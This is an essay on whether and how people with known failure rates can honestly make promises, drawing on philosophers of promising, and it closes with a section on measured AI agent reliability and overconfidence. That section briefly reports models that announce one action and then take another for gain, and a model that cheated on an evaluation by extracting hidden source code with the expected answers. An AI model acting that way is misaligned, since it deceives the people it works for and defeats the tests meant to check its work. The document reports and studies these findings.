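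Pruss's account answers part of Marušić's complaint that a promise to try is too weak a commitment. If the professor's first attempt at the review goes badly on Tuesday, she has as much reason to try again on Wednesday as she would after a plain promise. But the account works better when she might try and fail, because she gets unpredictable migraines, than when she might not try at all, because she tends to go sailing. In the migraine case, the student can count on her effort and only has to estimate how often it succeeds.

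Many commercial contracts include a similar promise. A company that takes over selling another firm's product may agree to use its "best efforts" to sell it. If sales fall because customers lose interest, the company hasn't broken this promise. It probably has broken it if it stopped advertising the product and moved its sales staff to its own brands. Parties often argue about how much effort the phrase requires, but an outsider can at least examine the company's budgets and compare how it treated similar products. The contract can also set a minimum, such as $50,000 of advertising a year.

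The professor could do the same by promising to spend six hours on the paper before Thursday. She and the student would then know whether she had kept her word. However, she might spend the six hours and have nothing useful to send, so the student would still need a second reader.

### Conditional promises

In a conditional promise, the promisor commits herself only if a stated condition holds. *Permissible Promise-Making Under Uncertainty* uses the example of a promise to take someone on a picnic if the weather is sunny. If the day is cloudy, the promisor has no obligation. She needn't consider going anyway, and she owes no apology for staying home.

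A condition in a promise is different from an excuse for breaking it. In *For Better or for Worse*, Liberman describes Betsy, who has promised to collect Anthony from the airport. The President then makes a surprise visit, and the traffic is so bad that the drive would take Betsy an hour, while Anthony could walk home in fifteen minutes. Liberman thinks Betsy is allowed to break her promise, but she has to warn Anthony in time and should try to make it up to him later. If she had promised to come only if the roads were clear, her promise would not require her to make anything up to him.

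A condition is harmless if it concerns something the promisee controls. Beddor suggests that someone who expects a friend to refuse a lift should promise to pick her up "if you'll let me". Conditions that cover the promisor's own failures are much harder to state.

D'Cruz and Kalef give the example of a piano student whose teacher demands a promise to practise for at least three hours every day until a recital. She might lose focus after two hours and stop improving, have a chemistry exam the next day, or find that the solitary practice is making her seriously depressed. Any list of exceptions would leave some out or make others too broad, so D'Cruz and Kalef think she may instead promise to try. She isn't fully committed to the piano, but they think she is entitled to decide which of her projects deserve full commitment.

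Even someone who could list every exception would face Marušić's dilemma again. Take the professor who wrote four of her last ten reviews, missing one because she was ill and five because she went sailing. If she had promised each review "unless I'm ill", she would have broken her promise on five of the nine occasions when she was well. If she adds "or unless I go sailing", she can keep the promise whether she writes the review or goes sailing.

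Liberman makes a similar point about a politician who promises to refuse corporate donations as long as she can win re-election without them. She may be certain that she will keep this promise. But most voters want her to refuse the money even when that is difficult, and if she needs it to win, her promise gives them no grounds to complain when she takes it.

Some conditions leave more of the commitment intact. In *For Better or for Worse*, Liberman argues that wedding vows are reasonable only if they apply for as long as the couple remain married. A spouse who promises fidelity on these terms has to be faithful in good times and bad, but not after a divorce. The philosopher Dan Moller objects that a commitment is pointless if either person may end it alone. Liberman answers that the vow still guides how spouses behave while they are married, and that leaving a marriage needs its own justification.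 Divorce is also a public and usually costly step, so a spouse can't escape the vow merely by wanting to, whereas the professor could escape her promise by going sailing. The other spouse will also normally know that the vow has ended.

A condition on the professor's promise is more useful to the student if she can check it herself while she still has time to find another reader. An illness the night before the talk would be a genuine reason for failure, but the student would learn of it too late.

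### A full promise with the odds attached

The professor could also leave the promise unqualified and add a forecast: "I promise to write it, but I missed three of my last ten." Beddor would presumably call this promise defective, since the professor is admitting that she doesn't know whether she will keep it. Whether it is also insincere depends on what people communicate by promising. Many philosophers think they communicate an intention to do the thing. Owens (2008) argues in *Promising without intending* that they need only communicate an intention to take on an obligation to do it, and considers examples of people who promise sincerely but don't intend to do what they promise. If he is right, the professor can sincerely take on the whole obligation and separately tell the student how likely she is to fulfil it.

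The student gets more from this than from "I'll try", because if the professor goes sailing after three evenings of work, she has broken her promise and can't answer that she made an effort. But she has to be careful how she expresses the doubt. Liberman (2020), in *The Mental States First Theory of Promising*, imagines someone who promises to attend a friend's show, then adds that he isn't committed to the plan and may get a better offer. Liberman thinks he hasn't made a genuine promise, because people who promise express a resolution that shouldn't give way to a better offer. The professor can say "I may fail" and still be under the obligation, but she takes the promise back if she says "I may decide not to".

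### Promising a rate instead of an instance

Some promisors commit to a success rate. Suppose a hosting company promises an online shop that the shop's website will be available 99.9% of the time each month. A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so the site can be down for about 43 minutes without the company breaking its promise.

Now suppose the site goes down for 40 minutes during the shop's biggest sale of the year, and the shop loses $8,000 in orders. The company has still kept its promise. The next month, the site goes down for 50 minutes in the middle of the night, and the shop loses nothing. This time the company has broken its promise. If the agreement provides for a 10% refund on a monthly fee of $200, the shop gets $20 for the second outage and nothing for the first.

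So if a company keeps its failures within the promised rate, a customer who meets one has no complaint about it. She can still use the rate to decide whether to pay for a second server on sale days, and she can hold the company to account if failures become more common. She should also check the period over which the company measures the rate. A company that promises 99.9% uptime over a 365-day year could keep its promise even if the site were down for almost nine hours in a single day.

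A promised rate works less well if each failure falls on a different person. The shop uses the site all month, so it benefits from every minute the site works. But suppose the professor promises her department that she will write nine in ten of the reviews that students ask her for. The tenth student gets no review and can't complain of a broken promise, because the professor's promise was to the department and covered only the average.

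The professor also chooses which reviews to skip, so once she has written nine, she could treat the tenth as time off. She could not do this if her failures were random, like those caused by migraines. Similarly, a spouse who promised to be faithful on 99.9% of days would be allowing himself an affair. Promising a success rate therefore works better for accidents than for failures of resolve.

For random errors, a rate can be easier to promise honestly than a single success. Suppose a machine makes an error at random on one task in 10,000. According to the lottery argument, it can't know that it will complete the next task correctly. In 100,000 tasks it will make ten errors on average, and the chance of more than 100 is negligible. So it can promise to stay within a limit of 100 with far more confidence than it can promise success on any single task. The lottery argument still applies, because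 the chance of exceeding the limit isn't zero, but almost everyone would readily say that the machine will stay within it.

A promisor needs to leave a margin for bad luck. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of failing each task, independently of the others, and promises to complete at least 90 of the next 100. Even if its failure rate stays the same, it has about a 42% chance of breaking the promise. If it promises at least 85, the chance falls to about 4%.

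### Making failure less likely

These alternatives all leave the professor as likely to fail as before, or more likely if the hedge weakens her motivation. In *Permissible Promise-Making Under Uncertainty*, Liberman says that people who doubt their own resolve would do best to find ways to become more certain of it. They might ask a colleague to check on their progress every day. Someone who has promised his mother not to argue with his uncle over a holiday dinner could ask to sit at the children's table. In *For Better or for Worse*, she suggests that a person with a history of cheating could delete a dating app and let their spouse set a password on the app store, so that they can't secretly reinstall it.

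The password works like Odysseus's ropes. Once his crew had tied him to the mast, he depended on their resolve instead of his own. He could have sincerely promised not to go to the sirens, because the ropes would have held him even if his own resolve had failed completely.

Carmen Trutanich's pledge to advertise himself as a liar if he broke his promise not to seek higher office was a much weaker form of self-binding. The penalty was itself only a promise, and he broke both. Liberman's proposal that Trutanich pay the newspaper in advance would fix this, but the arrangement would still work only if he couldn't cancel it later and cared more about the embarrassment than about the new job. Odysseus's method doesn't depend on what he would care about when the temptation came.

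Few people can physically stop themselves from putting off work, so the professor will have to rely on deadlines and supervision. Suppose the student's talk is three weeks away. The professor could agree to send comments on the first half of the paper within a week. This may get her to start earlier, and if the comments don't arrive, the student still has two weeks to find another reader. A deadline that only the professor knows about, and can move whenever she likes, has neither advantage. A colleague who calls every evening may be more effective, but then the professor is using someone else's time to make up for her own lack of resolve.

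She can also promise a precaution with confidence. She may doubt that she will write the review, but she can call the colleague while the student is still in the room, so that the arrangement is in place before she promises the review. She shouldn't assume that it will work, though, if she missed earlier reviews despite the same arrangement.

Making a promise can itself make the promisor more likely to succeed. Liberman calls this a "prophylactic promise", a term she borrows from Owens. She thinks it is normally disrespectful to promise a running partner that you will finish a marathon together if you believe there is a significant chance you will give up. But the promise may be acceptable if you will keep going because you don't want to let your partner down.

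A promise made to motivate oneself helps only if the promisor cares enough about letting the other person down, and the other person bears the risk that she won't. A running partner who knows this may be glad to help. The student with a job talk has much more to lose, and she hasn't agreed to help motivate the professor. The professor also promised the reviews that she never wrote, which is evidence that promising does too little to motivate her.

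A promisor who can't make success more certain can sometimes promise less. Liberman notes that this often fails, because an editor who needs a finished paper gains nothing from a promise to work hard on it or to finish the first section. A smaller promise could help the professor's student, though, because comments on half the paper could still improve the talk.

### Dishonest and empty hedges

Some hedges are so vague that the promisor can't break them. If the professor says "I'll see what I can do", neither she nor the student could say what would count as breaking her word. According to *Permissible Promise-Making Under Uncertainty*, this vagueness makes promises to try a particular problem in politics, because voters want to be able to check whether a candidate kept her promises. A candidate who promises to try to reduce the deficit can claim success after a single speech. Voters can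 check whether she kept a promise to introduce a bill in her first year.

A hedge can also move the whole risk onto the promisee. The car salesman keeps the deposit and can still sell the car to someone else, while the buyer has to rush to find the money and may still lose the car. Marušić also argues that a promise to try sometimes places undue burdens on the promisee. A student who hears "I'll try" has to guess how likely the review is, find a second reader and perhaps apologise to that reader if the professor writes the review after all. The professor has only protected herself from blame, but she could take on some of the burden by finding the second reader herself, or by promising to tell the student by a certain date whether the review is coming. She is much more likely to keep a promise to send that message than a promise to write the review.

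People who hedge every promise cause a different problem, because others can't tell which promises they are likely to keep. Suppose students ask the professor for 100 reviews. Fifty are of short papers, which she is 95% likely to review, and fifty are of long ones, which she is 35% likely to review. If she says "yes" to the short papers and "I'll try" to the long ones, students who know her habits can tell when they need a second reader. If she says "I'll try" every time, they can infer only that she writes about 65% of the reviews she agrees to. Either students with short papers will arrange second readers they almost certainly don't need, or all the students will learn to ignore the phrase and about 32 of those with long papers will get no comments.

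The professor has an incentive to hedge this way, because people will blame her if she says "yes" and fails, but hardly anyone will complain if she says "I'll try" and succeeds. To find out whether her hedges mean anything, a student would have to compare how often she delivers after "I'll try" and after "yes". If the rates are the same, the student should ignore the wording and plan around the rate.

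## Does a known failure rate weaken what the promisor owes?

Suppose the professor has written only two of her last ten reviews, tells the student so, and promises the next one anyway. The student answers, "All right, but I doubt I'll ever see it." If the professor then goes sailing instead of writing it, she hasn't deceived the student or dashed any hopes. Philosophers who disagree about why promises bind also disagree about whether she has wronged the student.

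### A promise that the promisee doesn't believe

On expectation theories, a promise binds because it leads the promisee to expect something. Scanlon's is the best known. His Principle F, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes in full, concerns a person who intentionally leads someone to expect that she will do a thing. Unless the other person releases her or she has a special justification, she must do it if three conditions hold:

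1. The other person wants to be assured that she will do it, and she knows this.
2. She acts in order to give that assurance, and has good reason to believe that she has given it.
3. Both of them are aware of these facts, and each knows that the other is.

The professor's promise doesn't meet this standard. The student doesn't expect a review, and the professor has no reason to think she has reassured the student. So Principle F doesn't oblige the professor to write one.

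Scanlon thinks a promise binds whether or not the promisee acts on the expectation that it will be kept. *Promising, Intimate Relationships, and Conventionalism* (Shiffrin 2007) discusses Scanlon's example of Harold, who gets a friend to promise not to tell Harold's new colleagues about an embarrassing incident. The friend has to keep the promise even though Harold would behave the same way without it.

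Scanlon saw that unreliable people cause trouble for his view. In his case of the Profligate Pal, a man with a history of broken promises asks for a loan and sincerely promises to repay it. The lender believes Pal is sincere but doesn't believe he will repay, and lends him the money anyway. Principle F doesn't require Pal to repay. According to Shiffrin, Scanlon concedes that it is counterintuitive to say Pal has no duty to repay, and suggests Pal owes the money for some other reason, such as gratitude.

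Shiffrin finds this unconvincing. If the money was a gift, it would be ungrateful to hand it back. The lender can also rule out that reading by telling Pal "I am not a charitable giver" and insisting that they have made a deal. And people usually have some further reason to do what they promise, such as kindness. If gratitude can explain away Pal's promise, these reasons could explain away many of the promises that Scanlon thinks are binding.

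She also extends the story of Harold. Suppose he is so vain about his secret that he thinks his friend Hedda is almost certain to gossip, and he tells her so. Hedda still has to keep quiet, even though gossiping would only confirm his low expectations.

Gratitude gives the professor's student even less of a claim, because the professor is the one offering a favour, whereas the lender did one for Pal. If a promisor whom nobody believes were bound only by gratitude, the professor would owe the student nothing.

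Expectations also come in degrees. A student who hears that the professor misses one review in five may be 80% confident of getting hers. Lewinsohn (2021), in *Limited Assurance*, describes people who won't promise to keep a secret but offer the assurance that they probably will. He assumes that this weaker assurance doesn't trigger Principle F, and adds that if it does, that would count against the principle. But if only full assurance counts, a promisor with quite a good record could escape her obligation by disclosing her failure rate.

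Lewinsohn's main example shows that assurance can also exist without the obligation. Jacob's father fears that Jacob will join the army. Jacob calms him by explaining that he objects to the war, has bad shins and has fallen in love. Later the romance ends, and Jacob changes his mind about the war and prepares to enlist. Lewinsohn argues that Jacob meets the conditions of Principle F but doesn't owe it to his father to stay home, though he would if he had promised to.

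Scanlon's account also faces the usual circularity objection, since the student may expect the review only because she thinks the professor is obliged to write it. Van Roojen, in *Scanlon's Promising Proposal and the Right Kind of Reasons to Believe*, replies that nothing in Principle F has to come first, as long as all its conditions hold together. This may rescue Scanlon's account of ordinary promises, but it doesn't help with the professor's promise, because the student doubts that a sense of obligation will lead the professor to write the review.

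### Authority over the act

Owens (2006), in *A simple theory of promising*, doubts that promises exist to let people know what others will do, though he agrees that people want to know this and often find out by accepting promises. He thinks people also want authority over what others do. If you promise me a lift home, I gain the right to require you to drive me, and I may want that right whether or not it helps me predict what you will do.

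On this view, the professor's record doesn't reduce what she owes. A debt of $100 may be worth only $20 to a buyer who thinks there is a 20% chance of repayment, but the debtor still owes $100. Likewise, the student can't count on the review, but she can demand that the professor put off the sailing trip.

Shiffrin also thinks people have the power to bind themselves directly by promising, but she bases it on personal relationships. She argues that autonomous people need to be able to form close relationships on terms of equal respect, and that they can't do this without the power to make binding promises. Someone with a record so bad that nobody trusts her needs this power too, because without it she would have no way to practise keeping her word or to show that she had changed. Shiffrin considers it unduly harsh to deny her this power permanently. This is a strong reason to treat the professor's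 eleventh promise as seriously as her first.

### Trust without a favourable forecast

Friedrich and Southwood (2011), in *Promises and Trust*, hold that a promisor invites the promisee to trust her to do something, and betrays that trust if she doesn't do it. Trusting someone in this sense means having faith in her character regarding that act. A woman who thinks her husband will be faithful only because she owns everything they have can predict what he will do without trusting him.

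In Friedrich and Southwood's main example, Albert has been unfaithful to Berta and sincerely promises to be faithful from now on. She replies that she isn't convinced, but will give him one last chance. If he has another affair, he can hardly defend himself by saying that she never believed him. Friedrich and Southwood suggest two ways to understand Berta's answer. Trust may be an attitude that doesn't require belief, or she may be giving Albert a chance to earn trust that she doesn't yet feel.

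If Berta had said she would never trust Albert again, she would have rejected his invitation to trust him, and he would have made no promise. Friedrich and Southwood also think nobody can genuinely invite someone while knowing there is no chance they will accept. Someone who sends a wedding invitation to a great-great-grandmother who can't leave her hospital bed is only making her feel included. A bad enough record might therefore make it impossible to promise.

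Shaver objects to this in *Promises as Invitations to Trust* (2020). If you promise to cut my lawn and I accept, you have to cut it even if I can't trust you. That seems right, and it suggests that acceptance matters more than trust. The student who said "All right, but I doubt I'll ever see it" accepted the professor's promise. If she had said "Don't bother, I'll ask someone else", the professor would owe her nothing.

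### Frequent failure and the practice of promising

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Rawls compares promising to a game with rules. Nobody can promise without a social practice of promising, just as nobody can hit a home run without the rules of baseball. Anyone who takes advantage of a just practice has to follow its rules, or she is free-riding on everyone who does. The professor takes advantage of the practice when she says "I promise", so she has to write the review whatever her record.

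Her failure rate also matters on Rawls's view because, if she breaks most of her promises, students may stop accepting promises from her colleagues too. Telling students her record limits this damage, because a student who was warned and then let down learns more about her than about promises in general.

However, van Roojen points out that practice views make it hard to explain why the promisee has a special complaint. If breaking a promise were wrong because it is free-riding, everyone who keeps promises could expect an apology as much as the promisee could. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace combine the two approaches, using the practice to explain why people must keep promises and expectations to explain why breaking one wrongs the promisee in particular. If the student never believed the professor's promise, this combined view seems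 to imply that the professor acts wrongly in breaking it but does not wrong the student. That is hard to accept, since only the student could have released the professor from the promise.

Hume thought that a promisor who breaks her word risks "the penalty of never being trusted again", a remark Friedrich and Southwood quote. Someone nobody trusts already suffers most of that penalty. She owes as much as any other promisor, but fear for her reputation will do less to make her keep her word.

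### What disclosure changes

The professor owes the review in full if she promises outright and discloses her record, and the student accepts. Her disclosure means she hasn't deceived the student, who was free to refuse or to find a second reader. Expectation theories give her the best case for saying her record cancels the obligation, but the stories of Pal and Hedda count heavily against those theories on this point.

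Disclosing a failure rate reduces the obligation if it changes what the promisor and promisee agree to, for example by adding a condition or replacing the promise with a forecast. But when the professor merely mentions her past failures while making a full promise, she isn't reserving a right to fail again.

Disclosure can also weaken the obligation indirectly. Riedener and Schwind, in *The Point of Promises*, argue that a promise strengthens a reason the promisor already had to do something for the promisee's sake, so the obligation's strength depends on that reason. In one of their examples, a violinist promises her neighbour not to play on Sundays, and her obligation weakens as he goes deaf. Similarly, if the student takes the professor's warning seriously and gets excellent comments from someone else, the professor's review matters less. Shaver notes that a promisee who protects himself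 against failure doesn't thereby release the promisor. So the professor should still write the review, though a smaller emergency might now justify missing it.

A known failure rate does not by itself weaken what the promisor owes. If the review arrived, it would help the student just as much whether its chance of arriving had been 20% or 95%.

### Warning and repair

Scanlon proposes three other principles about the expectations people create, and all three apply even where nobody has promised anything:

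- Principle M, which Lee (2010), in *Scanlon's Principle M*, quotes in full, forbids a kind of manipulation. It is wrong to get someone to do something by leading her to expect a return that one has no intention of giving, if she will foreseeably suffer a significant loss.
- The principle of due care requires people to avoid carelessly giving others false expectations that could cost them a lot.
- The principle of loss prevention applies to someone who has already created such an expectation, deliberately or carelessly. She has to take reasonable steps to protect the other person from the resulting loss.

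According to Pomona College's *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023), a set of course notes, Principle F requires a person to do what she led the other party to expect, whereas the other principles allow her to meet her duty by warning the other party or making up the loss.

In Friedrich and Southwood's example of the weaker kind of duty, a man tells a barman that he won't take a job in another town, then changes his mind. He may have to let the barman know, but he needn't turn down the job. A promise requires more than a warning, so Albert wouldn't honour Berta's trust by telling her in advance about his next affair. Similarly, the professor who warns the student that the review will be late gives her a chance to protect herself and perhaps to release the professor, but the student can still insist on the review.

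A warning has to come early enough to be useful. Suppose the professor says on 1 May that she has a 70% chance of finishing by the 20th, and another reader would need a week. If by the 12th she has written nothing and puts her chance at 30%, she should tell the student then. If she waits until the 19th, when she is certain to fail, her warning will be accurate but too late for another reader to take over. Someone who can't tell when she is failing can't give such a warning, so she should say so before promising, or have somebody else check her progress.

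What the professor owes after a failure depends on what the review was for. Riedener and Schwind contrast two broken promises. A father who promised his children not to smoke, and smoked at a party, owes them an apology and still must not smoke. A woman who promised her partner sexual exclusivity, and ruined the relationship with an affair, owes an apology and perhaps some reparation, but she needn't stay celibate after the break-up. If the student is giving the same talk again next month, the professor should still write the review. If not, a late review is worth little, and the professor should look for another way to help.

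Riedener and Schwind also allow some substitutes for the promised act. If Eve promises to wear her red jacket so that a friend can spot her in a crowd, she may wear an equally bright yellow coat instead, as long as she tells him in time. The professor could likewise keep her promise by finding a colleague whose comments would be at least as useful, provided the student wanted good comments and not specifically this professor's opinion.

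### Two translators who both fail

Suppose two translators, Nora and Paul, each miss one deadline in five. Each promises a client to translate a grant application by Friday for $400, payable on delivery. Nora tells her client about her record, and the client pays another translator $50 to be on standby. Paul says nothing, and his client assumes he is reliable.

On Wednesday, Nora and Paul each take on a better-paid job and fall too far behind to catch up. They admit it on Thursday morning. Nora's client uses the standby translator, who charges $500. Paul's client has to pay $900 for a rush job.

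| Cost to the client | Nora | Paul |
|---|---|---|
| Standby fee | $50 | $0 |
| Replacement translation | $500 | $900 |
| Saved by not paying the original translator | −$400 | −$400 |
| Extra cost | $150 | $500 |

Both translators have broken a promise without a good excuse, and both owe their clients an apology. Nora should also pay her client $100, the difference between the replacement's price and her own. She needn't refund the standby fee, because the client chose to pay it knowing the risk and would have paid it even if she had delivered. Although her disclosure made the loss smaller, she is no less responsible for breaking the promise.

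Paul should pay his client the full $500. He should also apologise for letting the client rely on him without mentioning a risk he knew about. He was careless in making the promise, and would have been even if he had delivered on time.

The difference is clearer if both fail because of a sudden fever. Nora has an excuse and has already told her client about the risk, so it is debatable whether she owes the $100. Paul has the same excuse for missing the deadline but none for hiding his record. If he had disclosed it, his client could have paid for a standby translator and lost only $150. He is therefore responsible for at least the other $350.

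Nora might instead have charged $300 on the understanding that the client would bear the cost of any failure. The replacement would have cost the client $200 more than Nora's price. Nora wouldn't owe that $200, even if she missed the deadline through her own fault, because the client would have accepted the risk in return for the lower price. She would still have to warn the client as soon as she fell behind.

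### Can a promisor buy off her duties?

If honesty about one's record were enough to cancel an obligation, unreliable people could easily escape their duties. Scanlon's theory is especially open to this worry. Thomsen (2011) explains in *Providing Assurance on Scanlon's Account of Promises* that Scanlon defends Principle F partly by pointing out how easy it is to avoid. Anyone who doesn't want to be bound can say "This is what I intend to do, but I may change my mind." Since this burdens the speaker so little, and other people have strong reasons to want assurance, Scanlon argues that nobody could reasonably reject the principle. But a professor could put that sentence at the bottom of every email and never owe anyone a review. Possibilists similarly complain that actualism lets people off because they are unreliable.

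The reply is that if the professor adds the sentence, she hasn't promised anything, so the student has no reason to turn down other readers or do anything for her in return. If she wants the student to count on her, she has to make a full promise, and then disclosing her record doesn't release her from it. Nora was honest and still had to pay $100, and a more cautious client might have hired someone else.

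This reply works only if the promisee can turn to someone else. Suppose the professor supervises the student's thesis, nobody else may approve it, and she announces that she reads only half of the drafts she receives. The student knows the risk but can't avoid it. The professor's job already requires her to read the drafts, and she can't cancel that duty by announcing anything. She has to become more reliable or arrange for someone else to take over.

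A disclosure can also be too vague to shift any responsibility. If Nora had said only that she sometimes missed deadlines, her client couldn't have told whether to pay for a standby translator. Paying $50 for a standby who would save the client $400 if the translator failed is worthwhile on average only if the chance of failure is above one in eight. The standby was worth paying for at Nora's actual rate of one in five, but wouldn't have been for a translator who missed one deadline in 50.

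## Do AI systems know how often they fail, and do they keep their word?

Developers can run an AI system on hundreds of tasks, so they can measure how often it fails much more precisely than a translator can measure her own reliability from her missed deadlines. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more text. They increasingly work as agents, meaning that they use software tools to complete a task over many steps. Their failure rates vary enormously with the length and type of task, and most models overestimate their chance of success. In experiments, they often announce one action and then take another when they stand to gain from it.

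### How long a task can an agent finish?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, summarises a model's abilities as a time horizon. The 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. METR measures length by how long a human expert would need, which may be far longer than the model takes. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and records their times. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the task's length.

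In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that these horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

A promisee usually needs better than even odds, and the horizon shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports METR's results for that model, which dates from late 2025. Its horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes, less than a tenth as long, at 80%.

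METR publishes no horizon for 99% success. We can get a rough idea of what one would look like by extending the curve through the two published points, on a logarithmic scale of task length:

| Success rate | Longest task for Claude Opus 4.5 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes | Published |
| 80% | 27 minutes | Published |
| 95% | About 2 minutes | Extrapolated |
| 99% | About 7 seconds | Extrapolated |

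The last two rows shouldn't be taken literally. METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. If one task in 50 is impossible because of a mistake in its instructions, even a perfect agent will score only 98%. Newer models also do better than this one, and METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow about as fast as the others. But the table shows why a 50% horizon of 27 hours doesn't mean a model can be trusted with a day's work. For the professor, a plain promise was better than hedging only if the chance of success was above 95%.

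An AI system with a 50% success rate may also succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 could tell these groups apart, it could promise outright to do the tasks it always completes and decline the ones it always fails. Running it again after a failure would help only with the tasks where its results are mixed.

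### How far to trust the figures

It is easier to establish that time horizons are growing than to measure a particular model's horizon. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, because METR's task set included few very long tasks and the best models could already complete most of the set.

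The human times are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data to allow for this. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if METR's human testers as a group were faster or slower than usual by as much as individual testers differ from each other, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. That error may matter little to a forecaster interested mainly in the trend, but someone deciding whether to rely on one model needs to know that model's actual horizon.

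An agent's record also goes out of date much faster than the professor's. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and its estimated horizon was more than twice as long. A company that replaces the model behind its service can't keep quoting the old failure rate, and the new model may have different weaknesses even if it fails less often overall.

Evaluators also have to decide what counts as success. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than with any other public model it had run in the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate of its horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such runs. If a promisee asked for a working program and got one that only reproduces the expected test results,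 the agent has clearly failed.

Agents appear to perform worse on real work than on these tests. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) gives data on how OpenAI's own researchers use agents. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the work of running a model after training. A researcher who knew only the 46% figure would trust the agents too little with the checks and too much with the inference code.

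Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate how well agents do in practice. Estimates based on models' scores on a general capability index put the 80% horizon (the length of task an agent completes 80% of the time) at 33 times what OpenAI's internal data imply and 41 times what Google's data imply. By Naam's figures, the 80% horizon for work at OpenAI is about 12 minutes. The comparison relies on converting one kind of score into another, and Naam acknowledges the objection that some tasks in the company data may have been impossible. Impossible tasks lower the measured success rate without showing that the agent is weak, though the person who assigned them is still left without a result.

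Some work has no clear test of success. METR asked models to design new evaluations and had its researchers judge the results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, although the newest models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. Writing the professor's review is closer to this kind of work than to writing a program that either runs or doesn't. The failure rate of an agent that writes such reviews would depend on somebody's judgment of what a good review is.

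### Do models know when they will fail?

To decide what to commit to, an agent needs access to its developer's measurements or a way to estimate its own chances of success. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents to estimate their probability of success before, during and after a task. The estimates were too high at every stage. Some agents predicted a 77% chance of success but succeeded only 22% of the time.

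An error of that size would reverse the professor's choice between promising and declining. With her values, a plain promise is worth 63 at a 77% chance of success, compared with 40 for declining. At the true rate of 22%, the promise is worth minus 25.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) tested Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models on 1,140 short Python programming tasks. Each model estimated its chance of success from a task's description and separately attempted the task. Every model overestimated its chance of success. The more capable Claude models tended to do so less, but the researchers found no such trend for Llama or GPT.

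Small models seem to be especially overconfident. *Blind Spots* (2026) compared small and large models on two sets of command-line tasks, one harder than the other. Before starting, GLM-5.2, the least overconfident model, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on the easier set and 15 on the harder one. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, overestimated its success rate by 38 and 41 points. All the models lowered their estimates for the harder tasks, but their success rates fell by more.

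If an agent always overestimated its chance of success by 15 percentage points, the agent or its developer could subtract 15 from each estimate. This would fix the agent's calibration, which is the match between its stated probabilities and how often it succeeds. But someone choosing which tasks to promise also needs discrimination, meaning that the agent gives higher estimates to the tasks it will complete than to the ones it won't. An agent that succeeds half the time and predicts 50% for every task is perfectly calibrated, but its predictions don't help anyone choose between tasks.

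*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) found limited discrimination in two small agents doing household tasks in a text-based simulation. The researchers recorded each agent's confidence at every step and checked how often a successful attempt had received higher confidence than a failed one, where guessing would score 50%. The agents scored 88% and 74% when the two attempts were at different tasks, but their confidence before the first step scored only 53% and 40% when both attempts were at the same task. So these agents could tell hard tasks from easy ones fairly well, but could not usefully predict in advance whether a particular attempt would succeed.

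Even during an attempt, an outsider could judge how it was going better by counting the agent's steps than by relying on the agent's confidence. Over all steps, the agents' confidence scored about 65% at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task, while the number of steps taken scored 75% and 68%. With small agents like these, the person waiting for the result might get an earlier warning by tracking how long the agent has been working than by relying on the agent to report a problem.

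The evidence is mixed on whether models' later estimates of their own success are better. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested eight models as embodied agents, which act in a physical or simulated environment. The models generally forecast near-complete success before starting, then lowered their forecasts towards the true result as they worked. But their estimates of how much they had already done became more biased, perhaps because they had to check both whether new actions had worked and whether earlier results still held. Their final assessments were more accurate than their initial forecasts, but also more confident, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 9% to 35%, depending on the model. Kaddour and colleagues, by contrast, found that estimates made before a task tended to separate successes from failures better than a standard review afterwards, though the difference wasn't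 always significant.

The accuracy of an agent's estimate also depends on how someone asks for it. Kaddour and colleagues got the best calibration by telling the agent to look for bugs instead of asking whether its work was correct. A developer can do the same before the agent reports that a task is done, and so may learn of a failure before the client does.

### Declining, guessing and reporting

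*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, the study of Python tasks, also let models choose whether to take on work when failure would be costly. Their decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates, but they overestimated their chances of success so much that they took on too much work. After seeing a record of their earlier failures, some models became less overconfident and chose better, while others didn't. This suggests that giving an agent its measured failure rate is worth trying but won't always be enough.

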